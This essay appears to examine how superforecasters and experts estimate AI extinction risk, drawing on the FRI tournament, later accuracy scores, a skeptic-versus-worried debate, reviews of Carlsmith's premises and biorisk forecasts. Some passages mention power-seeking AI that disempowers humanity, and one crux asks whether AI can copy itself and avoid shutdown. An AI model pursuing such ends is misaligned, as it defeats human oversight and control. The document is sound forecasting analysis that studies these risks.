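In "The Extinction Tournament", a July 2023 essay about the results, the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, compared with the tournament's range of roughly 0.3% to 5%, and asked whether he had to change his mind. He usually allows himself to disagree with experts who have bad incentives or reason poorly about probability. He wrote that the tournament could have been "deliberately designed to make me sweat", because neither excuse seemed to apply.

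Drawing on McCluskey's account, he argued that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI extinction before the tournament, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a smart person to absorb it. When he heard the skeptics' arguments, he recognized ones he had already rejected.

Alexander didn't simply adopt the tournament's figures. He distinguished between judging for yourself whether the evidence is convincing and treating yourself as one fallible forecaster among many. He considered a compromise in which you act on the consensus but keep your own estimate, so that people don't end up revising their views in response to one another's revisions. He could then keep 33% as his personal estimate even if he based his decisions on a lower figure.

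One reader objected that the case for AI extinction, unlike quantum physics, has no long proofs, and that participants could have understood it well and still found it implausible. Another forum user argued that when a long argument about the future doesn't persuade smart people with good track records, it probably isn't strong enough. He added that superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, while people who work on AI safety would have to give up the belief that their work is among the most important in history.

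The superforecasters' resistance to the arguments for extinction risk is some evidence against those arguments, but the poor quality of the debate weakens that evidence. Alexander's reply doesn't show that their estimates are too low unless his answers to the skeptics' arguments are good, and the tournament can't settle whether they are.

### The 2026 exchange

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion about whether forecasting research deserves its funding, a commenter called the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI "ludicrous" and said that nobody should base decisions on it. The commenter gave the estimate as 1%, but that was the figure for all causes, and the figure for AI was lower. The commenter wrote that the superforecasters had reached the wrong answer, however reasonable their procedures were, and also worried that FRI's advice had made AI companies' safety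 policies worse.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied that its work in this area had mostly concerned the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks, and that superforecasters and experts had largely agreed on those subjects. His reply addresses the worry about FRI's advice better than the charge against the extinction figure, which he didn't defend. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that typical experts and superforecasters had both often underestimated AI progress.

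Of the objections here, only the commenter's is a direct claim that the figure is too low, but it assumes its conclusion. It will persuade people who already have strong reasons to expect a high risk, and Thorstad could dismiss Ord's estimate of one in ten in the same way.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects high and low estimates alike. The essay argues that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence, because a probability has no authority by itself. On this view, the superforecasters' 0.38% is no better a guide to policy than Alexander's 33%. If the objection is right, Thorstad could no longer appeal to the forecasts, but he could still argue that those who claim a high risk must provide evidence for it.

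### Whom Karger would trust

Karger declined to choose when Rodriguez asked him in the interview which group to trust. He thought the superforecasters' track record counted in their favor, but that the experts might deserve more trust if technology is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both could be too high or both too low.

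Karger's experience of recruiting for the tournament gave him reasons to doubt that either sample was representative. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and expected the questions to be dull. Those who took part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Karger was less concerned about this, since the experts' figures resembled those in earlier surveys.

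He recommends trying both groups' figures in any decision that depends on them. If the decision is the same at 0.3% and at 3%, there is no need to choose between the groups. If it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident in it. The choice of group affects Thorstad's dispute with Ord over engineered pathogens, because Ord's estimate is far closer to the biorisk experts' figure than to the superforecasters'.

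## What later forecasts and outcomes show

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. (Clancy counts 59 questions in total, presumably by treating a question about several dates as one.) The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

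Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result on each of four tests.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
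| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached gold level at the olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had predicted 2035 and the experts 2030 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). FRI reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as superforecasters.

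Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

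The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both fields, which hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on climate technology. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four AI results, so they aren't independent failures. These results are good evidence that superforecasters misjudged the pace of AI, but weak evidence that they forecast worse in general.

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. People who worry about AI have sometimes forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose respondents were typically junior AI professionals.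 Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that very capable AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The respondents' median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly close to the actual results.

Superforecasters have since revised their views on when advanced AI will arrive. FRI now runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others. In spring 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 and its experts in 2050, assuming that most of the panel agrees by 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. In the tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, though the definition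 was different. If the two groups still disagree about the risk, it is probably not mainly because superforecasters expect AI to advance more slowly.

### Accuracy and estimates of risk

FRI also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their long-run risk estimates. It sorted participants into quarters by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

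This finding matters more to the dispute over extinction than the scores themselves. Skeptics could have argued that forecasting skill leads people to low estimates if accurate forecasters had tended to give them, and Alexander could have argued the reverse if they had tended to give high ones. Neither pattern appeared, so the scores give no reason to defer to either group on extinction. They also weaken the case for trusting the participants who best predicted other people's answers. Those participants gave lower estimates of risk, but the ones who best predicted real events did not.

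The test was crude, though. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Scores based on such questions measure skill imprecisely, so they can miss a real correlation. The median of all participants' forecasts did better than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

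More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that its skeptics had never properly understood the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people who were very worried about AI, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The skeptics read essays arguing for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

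Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which FRI defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI after GPT-4's release. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their average fell slightly even though their median rose.

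Simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. When FRI asked participants for the best arguments on each side, each group's account of the other's case largely matched the other group's own. The skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, while the worried group argued that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people may have been able to summarize an argument without fully appreciating its strength.

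However, FRI had chosen the skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, for their skepticism. All had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and kept to low estimates through months of debate. An estimate below 1% was normal for a superforecaster, but this group's starting median of 0.10% was well under the 0.38% of superforecasters in general, even though it covered collapse as well as extinction. The project therefore shows that informed skeptics can keep their views after 80 hours of serious argument, but not that a typical superforecaster would. The worried group was also atypical. FRI recruited it partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, and its estimate of 20% was far above the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction.

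The difficulty of killing the last survivors accounts for only part of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%. The ratio between them fell from about 167 to 32, which is still very large.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. FRI ranked these questions by the expected average change in those estimates, so a question about an alarming event ranked low if nobody thought the event would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with someone who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to her original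 25%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent.

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The effect is small partly because people who put the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher. A 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

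The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would shift their views, such as AI seeking power in harmful ways or the development of new lethal technologies. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither group expected progress in many AI abilities to change its estimates much. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence against their extinction estimates than they seem, because people with similar views said in advance that such progress would matter little to them.

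The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics not until 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Some of this agreement comes from counting outcomes milder than extinction, but much of the original dispute seems to be about speed. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

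One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction. The reader's views were close to the worried group's, but they thought AI was perhaps five times as likely to cause some extremely bad outcome as to wipe out humanity. The project's main question leaves out a future in which AI takes control and people survive, unless the population or economy also collapses.

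### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment asked other superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which Thorstad has criticized. The report divides the argument into six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true. Carlsmith published the superforecasters' medians from May 2023 alongside his own original estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

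| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced, planning AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of it seeks power and does at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
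| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They thought dangerous AI was more likely than he did, but were far more confident that people would contain it. These reviewers did not dismiss AI as hype, which McCluskey said many superforecasters in the tournament did.

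Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the medians of separate answers needn't multiply to the median of the combined one. Good Judgment also asked reviewers whether breaking the argument into stages had lowered their estimates, a known concern about the method. The superforecasters gave a higher probability, 6%, to existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

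Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The reviewers' written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-run questions. He also considered the last premise more a matter of ethics than of forecasting, though replacing the superforecasters' figure for that premise with his own 95% would raise the product of their medians only to 0.5%. He accepted that he couldn't ignore their forecasts altogether, because if higher ones would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. But he had already expected lower forecasts, so he learned less from them than he would have from a surprise.

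### Forecasts about biological risk

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions about what AI can do in biology. In its July 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

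Taken literally, the experts' answers implied the risk was now five times their baseline. Yet in FRI's next study, which began after this news, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The sample was different, and the definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But people may also change their forecasts less after an event than they predict they will, so the cruxes from the AI project should be treated with caution.

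Parry, Williams and colleagues report the second study in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

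The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, though the groups ranked in the same order in most of the checks that Parry and colleagues ran. The trial was also small. If Active Site divided the novices evenly, about five succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI.

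After FRI showed 65 of the forecasters the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters still expected AI to help more as it improved, and predicted that 11% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030.

The two studies are compatible because answering questions about experiments is different from carrying them out. The trial gives some support to Thorstad's doubts about how easily small groups could acquire biological weapons, but only for novices using mid-2025 models. It provides little evidence about skilled scientists or state programs later in the century.

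### Estimates of AI risk in 2026

The main risk figures from FRI's 2026 panel concern catastrophe, not extinction, so they can't replace the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, FRI gives the experts' estimates of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. For 2100, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

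Even the 10% is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The panel is a different group of people, so the gap may mean that the tournament's 30 or so AI specialists were more worried than experts in general, as critics of its recruiting suspected. It doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

Superforecasters on the panel were, if anything, more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%.

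Well-known individuals give much higher numbers, but often for different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts Elon Musk's estimate at around 20%, computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's at 10% to 20%, and AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's at 99.99%. It describes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, whereas FRI describes his 25% as a chance of human extinction. Hinton has said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".
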